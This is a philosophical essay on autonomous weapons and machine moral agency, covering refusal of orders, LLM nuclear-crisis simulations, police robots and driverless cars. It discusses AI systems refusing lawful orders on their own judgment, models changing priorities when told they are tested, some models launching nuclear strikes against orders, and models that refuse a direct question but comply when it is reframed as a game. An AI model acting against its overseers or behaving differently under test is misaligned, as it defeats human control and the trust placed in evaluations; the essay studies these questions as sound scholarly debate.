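The second half becomes more serious when we consider how an army would test a conscious machine. The army would need tens of thousands of trials to show that wrongful attacks were rare. The machine would have to believe the trials were real, since the models in Chupilkin's experiment changed their priorities when he told them about the test. So the army would have to deceive the machine repeatedly, sometimes into believing it had killed a child. The army would then alter or delete the versions that made the wrong choice. We would not allow an army to treat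 a recruit this way, though nobody objects when the subject is a guidance system.

Semler's unconscious agent would avoid both halves of the dilemma if such an agent is possible and has no moral standing. Mogensen's argument suggests it might have moral standing.

### A machine that can refuse

Even a machine with sound moral judgment might not do what its army wants. Bellaby distinguishes a weapon that acts autonomously within its programming from one that has autonomy, meaning it can reflect on its instructions and disagree with them. He thinks the second kind would be too unpredictable to use, because it might ignore its orders. Engineers could not guarantee its agreement without taking away its autonomy.

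But armies already rely on people who can disagree. MacIntosh (2017) argues that sending a robot is not very different from sending a soldier who may be more or less obedient or morally discerning, since in both cases we appoint an agent we don't directly control. Commanders accept the risk that a soldier will refuse, partly because soldiers rarely do and commanders know roughly what provokes a refusal. Bellaby's objection therefore depends on whether machines would refuse more often than soldiers, or for reasons nobody could anticipate.

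A machine's ability to refuse an order can be valuable even when the order is lawful. *Programmed to Obey* (2025) suggests that autonomous weapons could be incompatible with the humanitarian ethos behind the law of war even if they strictly complied with that law. A machine that could decline a lawful but pointless killing would partly address this concern.

However, a refusal doesn't prove that a machine is a moral agent. In *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, Holland Michel points out that a chatbot will decline to explain how to make mustard gas, or to count to a million. Arkin's governor could also veto an attack. Holland Michel worries that if a weapon blocks every unlawful strike, its commander may appear to obey the law without having chosen to. He thinks she is neither complying with the law nor breaking it, and that people should at least find a name for what she is doing.

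His concern is justified if the commander stops thinking because she expects the machine to catch her mistakes. But a commander whose legal adviser talks her out of an unlawful strike still decides for herself, because she hears the adviser's reasons and accepts them. A machine that explained its refusal would leave more of the decision to the commander than one that silently failed to fire.

An example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, which Zárdai retells, suggests that a machine that cannot refuse to fire may still be a moral agent. Black is about to shoot Jones. Without Black's knowledge, scientists have put a chip in his brain that will make him shoot if he decides not to. He shoots on his own and the chip does nothing. He could not have avoided shooting Jones, yet he seems responsible for it. Likewise, an army might fit a machine with an override that fires the weapon whenever the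 machine declines. If the machine fires for its own reasons, it may be responsible even though it could not have prevented the shot. If the override fires, the people who installed or used it are responsible. A moral agent must be able to conclude that it shouldn't fire, and to act on that conclusion when nobody interferes. If engineers have built a machine so that it can never reach that conclusion, it isn't judging the order.

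Commanders may also reject a machine's values without thinking of it as an agent. When Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, the Pentagon said its uses would be lawful and refused any further limits. President Trump then ordered the government to stop using the company's AI, with six months for the Pentagon to phase it out, according to Fortune (2026). Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, also objected to the "constitution" that guides Anthropic's model, complaining of "a different policy preference that is baked into the model", according to Gizmodo. The dispute was mainly over the company's terms, but an official who objects to a model's built-in preferences is unlikely to welcome a weapon that acts on its own moral judgment.

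### The warehouse

A commander orders a machine to destroy a warehouse full of artillery shells. She expects the strike to kill two civilian night watchmen. If the shells reach the enemy's guns by morning, they will probably kill about a dozen of her soldiers. Her legal adviser agrees that the strike is lawful. The machine refuses, and whether its refusal should stand depends partly on its reason.

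Perhaps the machine has seen a lorry full of refugees park behind the building. The commander approved the strike without knowing about them, so the machine should hold fire and tell her. A machine with good sensors and a sensible rule could do this without being a moral agent.

Or the machine may accept the commander's facts but judge that the enemy will probably move the shells before the strike, so that the watchmen would die for nothing. Reasonable officers disagree about such things. She should listen, because the machine may have noticed something about the enemy's habits. If she still disagrees, she should decide whether to attack, because she knows the wider plan, her superiors can dismiss her, and a court can try her.

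She also can't easily tell a conscientious refusal from a fault or sabotage. Fortune reports Michael's concern that a rogue developer could "poison the model" to make it ineffective for the military. A poisoned weapon and a conscientious one might look the same to her, and both might give eloquent reasons for refusing.

Finally, the machine may agree that the strike is lawful and proportionate but refuse because it thinks its own side's war is unjust. Armies differ on which orders a human soldier may refuse. American soldiers may disobey only clearly unlawful orders, while German practice also lets soldiers refuse orders that violate human dignity or serve no official purpose. Neither rule lets a single soldier stop a strike because he thinks the war is unjust.

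A commander may have the authority to decide whether a strike takes place without having a right to make this particular machine carry it out. If the machine refuses, she can send another weapon, and the machine should not interfere. She can also take it off duty, much as an army may discipline a soldier who refuses a lawful order. Using an override to fire its weapon would go further, like seizing a soldier's hand and pulling the trigger with his finger. This would seriously wrong the machine if it is a moral agent, but otherwise the override is just a way of fixing a faulty weapon.

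When there is no other weapon, a dozen people may die if the commander respects the refusal, and she might reasonably decide that saving them outweighs the wrong to the machine. But the machine should not be allowed to attack on its own judgment. If she forbids a strike that it thinks is right, it should hold fire, because otherwise it would be waging war without her authority.

### Whether a good judge may kill

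Even if the machine agrees to destroy the warehouse, its moral agency doesn't obviously give it the authority to kill anyone. A dentist who lives near the front is as much a moral agent as any general, and she may know the law of war thoroughly and have excellent judgment. Most armies would still not treat her as a soldier if she shot an enemy sentry from her window.

One explanation, from Skerker and colleagues, is that everyone has a duty to support just institutions, including foreign ones, and so gives up certain protections against the people who serve them. A foreign police officer doesn't wrong a tourist by ordering her out of the street, though a passer-by has no right to give the same order. Likewise, a soldier gives up his protection against enemy soldiers who serve their political community and follow the rules of war. Good judgment alone doesn't remove that protection, so the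 dentist wrongs him.

On the revisionist view, whether the sentry may be killed depends on what he has done. If he is helping to invade the dentist's country and is partly responsible for that threat, she may be justified in shooting him even if she belongs to no army. A machine that was a moral agent might then have the same permission, but only if it, like her, was on the just side. It would need to judge correctly which side that was, which may be harder than being right about the warehouse.

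Even on Skerker and colleagues' account, the machine would not have to be a citizen. Foreigners in the French Foreign Legion fight with the same standing as other French soldiers. A mercenary who fights for pay outside the armed forces may be just as capable of moral thought, but the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions denies mercenaries the right to be combatants. The mercenary lacks a recognised place in a state's forces, under its command and discipline, and a state could give a machine such a place.

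But a machine built for war, unlike the legionnaire, didn't choose to enlist. Skerker and colleagues apply their model to volunteers and leave conscripts to a separate argument. To count as a volunteer, the machine would need real alternatives, including the chance to leave. It would also have to accept that enemy soldiers may kill it in return. If it could be restored from a backup, those soldiers might complain that it was risking far less than they were, though so is a drone pilot on another continent.

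More intelligence would not give a machine the authority to kill. A general from a neutral country may be wiser than every officer in a war, but he still has no authority to order an attack in it. Intelligence might give a state a good reason to appoint him, or to appoint the machine.

### Telling an agent from a good talker

An army would also have to find out whether its machine was a moral agent. The machine's statements about itself are poor evidence, because a language model can write like a moral agent without being one. Suppose, using invented figures, that an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that a machine is a moral agent. She expects fluent, remorseful talk about a killing from 95% of moral agents and from 90% of machines that only imitate them. Hearing such talk should raise her estimate only to about 10.5% (0.095 ÷ 0.905). Any other behaviour that is almost as likely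 from an imitator as from a moral agent would also be very weak evidence.

Better evidence would be something an imitator would seldom do. Suppose the machine trained on the opinions of slave-trading shipowners began to object to the slave trade, gave reasons that nobody had taught it, and acted on them even when it lost a reward by doing so. If the investigator would expect this from half of real agents and one in 20 imitators, the same 10% would rise to about 53%. Today's models are harder to test in this way because their training data already includes abolitionist writing.

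Semler's four capacities suggest other tests. If a machine responds to moral reasons, its verdict should not change when researchers reword the question or tell it that it is being tested. Researchers could also alter its internal workings to check whether the reasons it gives produce its decisions. A good combat record would be weaker evidence, since it might come from better sight and faster reactions.

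Tests like these might show that the machine responds to moral reasons, but not whether it has experiences. Bales notes that prominent theories attribute consciousness to certain kinds of information processing, which future AI systems might also perform. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review of three recent books, calls it a reasonable scientific prediction that near-future systems will deliberate consciously at least as well as people do. In *The moral ambiguity of the AI consciousness debate*, Wasserziehr (2025) cautions that the word "consciousness" is ambiguous, especially when applied to things that aren't alive. Two researchers could therefore agree that a machine is conscious and still disagree about what anyone owes it.

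In *The Full Rights Dilemma for AI Systems of Debatable Moral Personhood*, Schwitzgebel expects AI development to produce systems that may be persons or may fall far short, with no way to tell which. Treating them as persons could mean sacrificing people for things that have no interests worth the sacrifice, while treating them as equipment could mean doing them terrible wrongs. An officer would face this choice if such a machine were trapped under fire and calling for help. Three soldiers sent to rescue it might die for a piece of equipment, but leaving it there might mean abandoning a person under her command.

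An army would be a poor judge of whether its weapons were persons, because it would be expensive to find that ten thousand of them were. It could also have the machines trained to deny having feelings, which would make their testimony worthless. The safest policy would be not to arm any machine whose status is seriously in doubt. Armies would then have only weapons that are clearly not moral agents, so the objections that only a moral agent could meet would still apply.

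## What happens when many machines may kill

Even if an army's machines attacked only lawful targets and spared anyone who surrendered, its country might fight more wars, because fewer of its soldiers would die in each one. In *On banning autonomous weapons systems*, the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini (2016) distinguished narrow consequences from wide ones. Narrow consequences are what happens on the battlefield, above all who dies in an attack. Wide consequences include whether wars start, how rivals arm themselves, and whether the threat of nuclear retaliation still deters states from attacking each other.

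*The ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2017) points out that people who defend autonomous weapons by their consequences usually count only the effects on the battlefield. Arkin's argument depends on the world beyond the battlefield staying the same. But suppose, with invented figures, that machines cut civilian deaths in an average war from 10,000 to 4,000, and governments then start three wars instead of one. In total, 12,000 civilians would die instead of 10,000, and many more soldiers might die too.

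*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) deliberately leaves out arms races, cost and relative military strength. That is reasonable when comparing two ways of carrying out one attack. But the article concludes that governments shouldn't ban the weapons for now, and the omitted effects may matter most for that decision. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls such effects systemic risks, which can arise even if no single AI system behaves badly.

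### Leaders whose own soldiers are safe

When soldiers die in a war, voters get angry and legislators try to restrain the government. If machines do the fighting, fewer soldiers die, so legislators have less reason to intervene and the government can go to war more freely. Austria made this argument at the United Nations in 2014, saying that risking soldiers' lives "makes States think twice".

Amoroso and Tamburrini's main example is Syria in 2013, when the American and British governments gave up plans to attack the Assad regime after the public and legislators opposed them. But both governments were considering strikes from a distance, without ground troops, so people objected even though few of their own soldiers would have been in danger, which weakens the example. NATO's air war over Kosovo fits the argument better, since governments kept their pilots at a safe altitude and fought for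 weeks, but we can't tell from one war whether they would have stayed out if pilots had been dying.

Remote-controlled aircraft already keep their crews safe, so the main thing autonomy adds is scale. An air force that needs a crew for every drone can fly only as many drones as it has crews, while one officer might launch hundreds of autonomous ones.

Reducing the risk to a country's own soldiers may sometimes do good. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof expects that autonomous weapons would make American presidents more willing to intervene for humanitarian reasons. A government that would let a massacre happen rather than lose 200 soldiers might send machines to stop it. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that such interventions are illegal without the Security Council's approval, so more of them would mean more violations of the ban on using force. Their reply doesn't address the harm to the people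 facing the massacre. A better reply is that the weapons would also let governments wage wars of aggression while losing fewer soldiers.

Weaker states may also have the most to gain. A country of five million people cannot match the army of a neighbour with a hundred million, but it might build enough machines to make an invasion hopeless. If the neighbour realises this, it may not invade. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that purely defensive systems such as Iron Dome need not be destabilising, and that this counts against a complete ban. *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* (2024) goes further and argues that security worries justify regulation, but that supporters of a ban haven't proved their case. But a drone that can stop tanks at the border can usually fly across it as well.

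More intelligent machines would probably make governments more willing to go to war, because a government has fewer reasons to hesitate when its machines can reliably win quickly and spare civilians. An intelligent machine might warn a leader that the war will go badly, but leaders have ignored human advisers who said the same.

### Rivals who cannot afford to wait

Sparrow doubted that armies would keep requiring human approval for long. The manager of the US Army's main robotics programme, whom he contacted in the 2000s, was quick to insist that a human would approve any use of lethal force. But the advantages that lead armies to buy armed robots also give them a reason to let the robots decide when to fire.

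Speed is the clearest of these advantages. Cantrell's *Arguments for Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* explains it with a theory about fighter pilots. Each pilot repeatedly observes, works out what is happening, decides and acts, and the one who completes this cycle faster can defeat the other. As the cycle gets shorter, people become too slow to take part. Something like this has already happened in missile defence, where Iron Dome's operators have only a split second to cancel an interception.

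An example with invented scores shows how competition could spread this to other weapons, and why better machines might speed up the spread. Two rival armies each choose whether a human must approve attacks, and the scores measure how secure their countries are. An army that drops the approval requirement acts faster, but its machines' errors then harm it, for example when the machines hit its own troops.

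| What the armies do | If machine errors cost 1.5 points | If machine errors cost 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep human approval | 3 each | 3 each |
| Only one drops it | 2.5 for the army that drops it, 1 for the other | 3.5 for the army that drops it, 1 for the other |
| Both drop it | 0.5 each | 1.5 each |

When errors subtract 1.5 points, each army does better by keeping approval, whatever its rival does. It scores 3 instead of 2.5 if the rival keeps approval, and 1 instead of 0.5 if the rival drops it. When errors subtract only 0.5 points, each army does better by dropping approval. It scores 3.5 instead of 3 if the rival keeps approval, and 1.5 instead of 1 if the rival drops it. Both armies therefore drop approval, and each scores 1.5 instead of 3. The improvement in the machines leaves both countries less secure, even though each army made the better choice for itself.

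The result depends on the armies being unable to check on each other. If they could, each might keep requiring human approval for as long as its rival did. But a weapon's software determines whether it waits for that approval, and software is much harder to inspect than a missile silo.

Speed also matters less in most of war than in missile defence. An ammunition depot will usually still be there after an officer has spent ten minutes deciding whether to strike it. Rivalry has also not made governments openly give up human control over nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use them. Such promises are easy to make and hard to verify, but they suggest that armies don't always choose speed. The pressure to let machines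 decide is strongest where waiting means losing the weapon, as when an enemy jams a drone's radio link.

### Crises between machines

Suppose a patrol drone mistakes a turning warship for one that is about to attack, and fires. The warship's automatic defences fire back, other drones join in, and within a minute both sides have lost ships. When the two leaders hear about it, each must choose between accepting the loss and retaliating. After the first mistake, every machine may have responded reasonably to what it detected.

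The danger is greatest when nuclear weapons are involved. Amoroso and Tamburrini worry that fast swarms might destroy a country's nuclear missiles before it could launch them. A government that feared this would have a reason to strike first. But some research finds that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them, and an enemy who is sure of retaliation has less reason to attack. However, automatic retaliation is harder to stop after a false alarm.

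No known war has begun in this way. The closest evidence comes from simulations in which language models play governments.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers through 21 crises. Each turn, each side announced what it intended to do, then secretly chose an action from a list running from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement. Sometimes an accident made a nuclear-level action more extreme than the side had chosen, and only that side knew it was an accident.

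At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. Over 329 turns, no model chose any of the eight options that made a concession. A player reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times an accident turned a smaller escalation by GPT-5.2 into all-out war.

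GPT-5.2 was also much more aggressive under a deadline. It lost all four games that had no deadline, mostly because it held back and its opponents took advantage. With a deadline, it won six of eight, partly because opponents had come to expect restraint. An army that had tested it only in open-ended crises would have thought it much safer than it was. But deadlines may not always have this effect. In the simpler repeated game of *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), the model agents went to war later if they knew when the game would end.

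Payne's rules may explain much of the violence. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, so a model that refused to escalate was playing badly. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game with different rules. The models again led two nuclear powers, but they set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of picking from a list. The crisis ended without war, and did so again after one side received extra nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told the better-armed side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

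They ran each version only a few times and can't say whether the goals or the free choice of moves mattered more. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, instead blame the models' training texts, which contain much more about threats and deterrence than about backing down. If goals turn out to be the cause, that is only partly reassuring, because armies give commanders goals and would give them to machines too.

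### Why a low rate can still be dangerous

A much larger study found far less nuclear use. Jensen and colleagues wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation, and varied the country in charge and some of the wording. They gave each version to eight models five times and collected about 380,000 answers. When asked how far to escalate, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

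GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the contrast cannot be due only to the choice of models. Jensen and colleagues asked single questions with no opponent to respond, while Payne's crises lasted many turns. A small risk in each decision adds up over many turns, so a model that looks safe one decision at a time may be dangerous over a whole crisis. If a model had a 2% chance of choosing a nuclear strike at each turn, independently of the other turns, it would have about a 33% chance of doing so at least once in 20 turns (1 − 0.98²⁰).

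The answers were also inconsistent. All five answers to an escalation question agreed only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases a model chose a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. On average, models chose nuclear threats or strikes in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

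Wording can push models in either direction. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) found that eight models' escalation rate in a game about Greenland rose from 10.7% to 28.6% when the scenario emphasised coercion. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several of nine models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game.

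*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports two ways to make a model escalate less. A small model, Mistral 7B, played eight countries over 14 simulated days. Telling it to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57%, and making its answers less random cut the score by 48%. This is encouraging, but the study didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims. Payne's results suggest that a country can lose a crisis by showing restraint, and a government that was losing could delete the de-escalation instruction.

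### How human players compare

Unlike the studies by Payne and by Jensen and colleagues, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) had people play the same scenario as the models. In 48 teams, 214 national security experts played through a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan, and three models simulated similar teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The number was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

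The more capable models were therefore less like the experts, but they were not simply more violent. GPT-3.5 was the most willing of the three to fire on Chinese vessels, and all three were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. The simulated teams also argued too little, and even describing their members as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their choices. An army that replaced its advisers with such models might lose the disagreement that sometimes stops a bad plan.

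All three models are old, and a newer study suggests that a model's first few moves can be a poor guide to its later ones. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with human results in four crisis simulations. The models chose much as people did at first but diverged in later rounds, while still explaining their choices in terms of stability and cooperation.

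Because the models took turns, none of these experiments tested speed. They show what machines might choose in a crisis, but not what happens when machines act too fast for people to intervene.

Greater intelligence could prevent the first mistake, such as misreading a turning ship, or find a compromise that neither government had considered. But it hasn't reliably produced restraint. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites tests of 12 models in which better reasoning did not reduce catastrophic choices, and some models launched nuclear strikes against orders. In one of Payne's games, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's repeated empty threats might hide a real strike, yet still predicted that it would only threaten again. Two very intelligent machines would still have to guess each other's intentions, and each might have good reason to deceive the other.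 A pause long enough for the two governments to talk might help more than making either side's machine more intelligent.

### A ruler who no longer needs soldiers

Machines could also change who holds power within a country. A dictator who wants to crush a protest needs thousands of people willing to shoot, and some of them may have relatives in the crowd. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers ordered to fire on demonstrators mutinied instead, and the tsar abdicated within days. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, warns that a leader with such weapons would not have to fear mutiny, because robots would not identify with their victims. The legal scholar Marco Sassòli adds that robots, unlike soldiers, would never decide that a ruthless leader's cause was unjust and abandon him.

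Soldiers are an unreliable safeguard against the killing of civilians. In Beijing in 1989, the Chinese army shot its way through the crowds. But a ruler can't be sure that troops will obey, and that uncertainty may prevent some massacres. Nobody has yet seen a regime survive because machines replaced its soldiers, so the argument that machines would remove this safeguard is based on what soldiers have done in the past.

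A ruler with an army of machines would still depend on people. Engineers have to maintain the weapons, factories have to supply parts, and whoever controls the software might turn the weapons against the ruler. However, a few hundred engineers are easier to watch and pay than a hundred thousand soldiers. The machines could also protect an elected government from a military coup, since soldiers who can disobey a dictator can do the same to a president.

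Amoroso and Tamburrini think international controls could keep autonomous weapons away from oppressive regimes. Such controls might work for advanced aircraft, but they would be much harder to apply to drones whose computers cost a few hundred dollars, and they would not stop a regime from building its own weapons.

Greater intelligence makes this danger worse if the machines remain obedient, because they could replace the engineers as well as the soldiers. An intelligent machine that could refuse an order on moral grounds might restore the old safeguard, but a dictator would try to buy or train machines that never refuse. Such machines might accurately identify the leaders of a protest and shoot only them. That would harm fewer bystanders than frightened soldiers firing into a crowd, but the machines would also carry out killings that some soldiers would have refused.

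## Machines that may kill outside war

A soldier may lawfully kill an enemy soldier who is asleep, but a police officer may not kill a sleeping murderer. In peacetime nobody becomes a lawful target by belonging to a group, so a killing needs some other justification. Police robots, armed robot guards and driverless cars help to separate objections to killing in war from objections to machines killing at all.

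### When police may kill

UN principles from 1990 allow police to use firearms to defend themselves or others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and in a few related cases, such as stopping the escape of someone who poses that kind of danger. Lethal force must be a last resort, as Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) explains, so an officer must keep talking while it is safe to do so. Geneva Academy's *Defending the Boundary* contrasts the duty of police to justify force against each individual with the law of war, which can permit killing people because of the category they belong to.

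This limits what people can decide before they send a machine. A commander who sends drones against invading tanks has a reason that covers every crew still fighting. A police chief has no such reason for every man holding a knife in a city centre, since one may be attacking his wife while another is a cook on his way home. Someone or something has to judge the threat on the spot. Heyns's demand for fresh consideration of each killing was hard to apply to the lieutenant in the orchard, but it is close to what the law already requires of police. The legal standard doesn't by itself settle whether a human has to do the considering.

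Human Rights Watch doubts that machines will ever understand people as well as people do, or that they could talk to someone well enough to calm him down. The second doubt is weaker now that language models converse fluently. But someone who meets an armed machine may not know how to behave, and the machine may mistake his fear for aggression. Better software could allow for this, but it might still fail to calm a man in a psychotic crisis if the machine itself frightens him.

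### A robot has no life to defend

Officers who shoot someone often explain that they feared for their own lives. A robot has no life to lose, so nobody can use that justification for a robot. San Francisco paid about $268,000 for one of its heavy robots, according to the San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy*. A man who attacks that robot with an axe commits a crime, but police may not kill him to protect the robot.

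The remaining justification for letting a machine kill outside war is the defence of other people. If a gunman fires at a robot that is shielding a wounded child, the danger to the child may justify shooting him, but a robot that is alone can retreat or let him destroy it. Armies have more latitude to let robots defend themselves. *The comparative ethics of artificial-intelligence methods for military applications* argues that self-defence matters less for robots because armies can replace them cheaply, but that a limited form may still be appropriate to preserve an army's capabilities during a conflict.

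This justification doesn't cover a remote-controlled robot either, because its operator is safe. Paul Scharre told Levenson (2022), a New York Times reporter, that officers who are out of danger can use tear gas or flash bangs instead of killing. *Policing Police Robots* likewise suggests that robots may reduce injuries to suspects as well as dangers to police. But the ACLU of Florida, a civil liberties group, expects police to overuse force once they can apply it remotely without risk to themselves. Both predictions could be right, because a robot weakens the legal case for each shooting but also makes it easier to shoot. The larger effect will depend on whether courts and police chiefs enforce the stricter standard.

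A machine might have a life to defend if it had experiences and an interest in its own survival, but greater intelligence alone would not give it one.

In 1967 an Iowa couple, tired of break-ins at an empty farmhouse, rigged a shotgun to fire when anyone opened a bedroom door. It wounded Marvin Katko, who had come to take old bottles and jars. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971) the Iowa Supreme Court upheld damages against the couple, reasoning that owners may not do with a device what they could not lawfully do in person. The same principle applies to a robot guard. Even if the robot were intelligent enough to tell a thief from a firefighter, which a rigged shotgun cannot do, its owner would still have no right to have it shoot the thief.

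### Dallas, and a robot that decides alone

In July 2016 a gunman in Dallas killed five police officers and took cover in a college building. After hours of negotiation, police sent in a bomb-disposal robot carrying an explosive charge and detonated the charge beside him. *Allowing Killer Robots for Law Enforcement Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2023) describes this as apparently the first time police had used a robot to kill. Officers controlled the robot, chose the target and could have called off the attack, so most objections to autonomous weapons don't apply. The remaining question is whether they had to kill him then or could have kept everyone out of his reach and waited.

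If the police had sent an autonomous robot with orders to stop the armed man, it might have met someone holding a pistol on the stairs. That person could have been the gunman, a wounded officer or a student who had picked up a dropped weapon. The robot would have had to work out which, and then whether the person was still a threat. If it had killed the student, her family would have had the same difficulty assigning blame as the families of the people in the bombed column.

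Police also have less need for autonomy than armies do. A siege usually leaves time for a person to decide, and few criminals jam radio links. Autonomy would be most useful in a school shooting, where a robot already in the building might reach the gunman minutes before any officer. But the robot is expendable, so instead of shooting him it could drive straight at him or put itself between him and the children.

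In 2022 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 to let police kill with robots when lives were at imminent risk and officers could not subdue the threat by other means. CNAS's *How ‘Killer Robots’ Can Help Us Learn from Mistakes* (2023) recounts that the board reversed itself a week later after a public outcry. The robots were remote-controlled, and only three senior officials could have authorised lethal use, according to the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots*. So the outcry was against police killing by robot even with a human making the decision.

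The San Francisco Police Department's equipment policy now forbids using robots as a deadly force option. The department's *Department General Order 10.12* (2026), a draft released for public review in February, would also forbid using drones as a force option of any kind. Officers used small throwable scouting robots seven times in 2025, without injuries, according to the department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy 2025 Annual Report* (2026), but those uses are not evidence of how police would use armed robots. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors (2026) approved the report in June and authorised continued use of the equipment.

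Many other American cities have no such rule. In *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, Guariglia (2026) writes that lawmakers and residents across the country are discovering that no law protects them from armed police drones and robots. The UN Human Rights Committee has recommended that states not operate autonomous weapons lacking human compassion and judgment, in war or peace, unless their use conforms with the right to life. This recommendation does not rule out a machine that could meet that standard.

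San Francisco's rule would forbid a repeat of Dallas even if an officer would probably die storming the building. A city might reasonably accept that risk, since such sieges are rare and permission for rare cases tends to expand to other cases. But this argument is about police departments, and it applies equally to remote-controlled and autonomous robots.

### What a driverless car decides

A driverless car also affects who dies. When it overtakes a cyclist, it can leave her more room by moving towards the oncoming traffic, which shifts some of the danger from her to the people in the other lane. Over billions of trips, a difference of a few centimetres will probably change who is killed. But the car doesn't single anyone out to be killed, and nobody's death helps it reach its destination, whereas a weapon's attack fails if its target escapes unharmed.

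Discussions of driverless cars often obscure this difference by starting from the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* says that bringing in this puzzle is "more like a death knell" for serious discussion of the cars' ethics. On a real road the outcomes are uncertain, and engineers set general policies long before any emergency. But a car whose software estimated the ages of two pedestrians and steered into the older one would be choosing a victim much as an autonomous weapon does. In 2017, a German government ethics commission rejected sorting people by such features.

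The safety record so far is good. Researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles its cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had. This is the company's own study, and it covers too few miles to show much about deaths. There is a little over one death per 100 million miles on American roads, so human drivers might well have killed nobody over the same distance.

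*Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* (2016) argues that if self-driving cars become safe enough, driving yourself will be as impermissible as driving drunk, and a ban on new ordinary cars will be justified for much the same reasons as compulsory vaccination. This resembles the argument that armies should use machines if the machines wrongly kill fewer people than soldiers do.

### The charge of a double standard

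Dombrovszki thinks philosophers unfairly judge autonomous weapons more harshly than self-driving cars. Hackers could take over either one. A car must understand a police officer's hand signals and pedestrians who step out where they shouldn't, which he considers no easier than telling soldiers from civilians. When a car kills someone, it may also be unclear whether its manufacturer or its owner is responsible. People who write about cars try to solve that problem, but people who write about weapons often treat it as grounds for a ban.

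He is right about responsibility. The parents of a pedestrian killed by a self-driving car have as much claim to an answer as the parents of a civilian killed by an autonomous weapon. If having no one to blame doesn't rule out the car, it can't by itself rule out the weapon. His comparison between recognizing pedestrians and telling soldiers from civilians is weaker. He argues that both sides in a war have an interest in keeping soldiers and civilians distinguishable, but guerrillas often hide among civilians, whereas hardly any pedestrians try to fool a car.

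Purves, Jenkins and Strawser object that machines cannot act for the right reasons, which seems to condemn any car that makes a life-or-death choice. They anticipated this problem and give two answers. First, people build cars for peaceful purposes, and lethal decisions are not part of a car's everyday work. Second, cars will rarely make such decisions, while weapons will make them all the time.

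Dombrovszki replies to the second answer that soldiers are legitimate targets, so only accidental killings of civilians should count, and by that measure the difference is small. This reply misses the objection that something is wrong even when the machine kills a lawful target. But the appeal to rarity has its own problem, because if every lethal choice by a machine is wrong, making fewer of them reduces the wrong without removing it, and a hundred million cars might make a great many such choices.

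The answer about purpose is better. Dombrovszki points out that a weapon in a just war also has a good purpose, such as protecting innocent people and restoring peace. But the weapon achieves it by killing or disabling someone, while a car doesn't need to hurt anybody to take its passenger to work. Many moral philosophers think harm intended as a means is harder to justify than harm that is merely foreseen. On that view, it is largely fair to hold cars and weapons to different standards, except on objections that don't depend on intent, such as those about hacking and blame.

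Purves and his co-authors are willing to give up the distinction. They think any machine that makes life-or-death decisions should have to meet a high standard, and that perhaps none could. If Waymo's figures hold up and also apply to deaths, keeping the cars off the road for that reason would mean that many more people die through human drivers' mistakes, and few of them would be consoled that a human was responsible.

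### When the victim agrees

A passenger who gets into a driverless taxi accepts some risk of dying. That weakens her complaint if the car crashes through nobody's fault, but her acceptance doesn't bind pedestrians. Agreeing to a risk also isn't the same as agreeing to be killed. For example, a soldier who enlists accepts danger without consenting to any particular attack on him.

Heyns mentions euthanasia as one of the decisions people might hand over next if they let machines kill in war. A machine has already carried out euthanasia, but the patients made the decision. In 1996, when assisted dying was briefly legal in Australia's Northern Territory, the doctor Philip Nitschke connected a laptop to a device that could give a lethal injection. The device gave the injection only if the patient confirmed on the laptop that they wanted to die. Four people died this way.

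In a harder, hypothetical case, a woman with early dementia lives in a country where people can arrange an assisted death in advance. She asks that a machine judge when she no longer knows her children, and then end her life. She trusts its judgment and wants to spare her husband and her doctor the task. The machine itself makes the lethal decision and feels nothing, but it is hard to see how it insults her by doing what she chose it to do.

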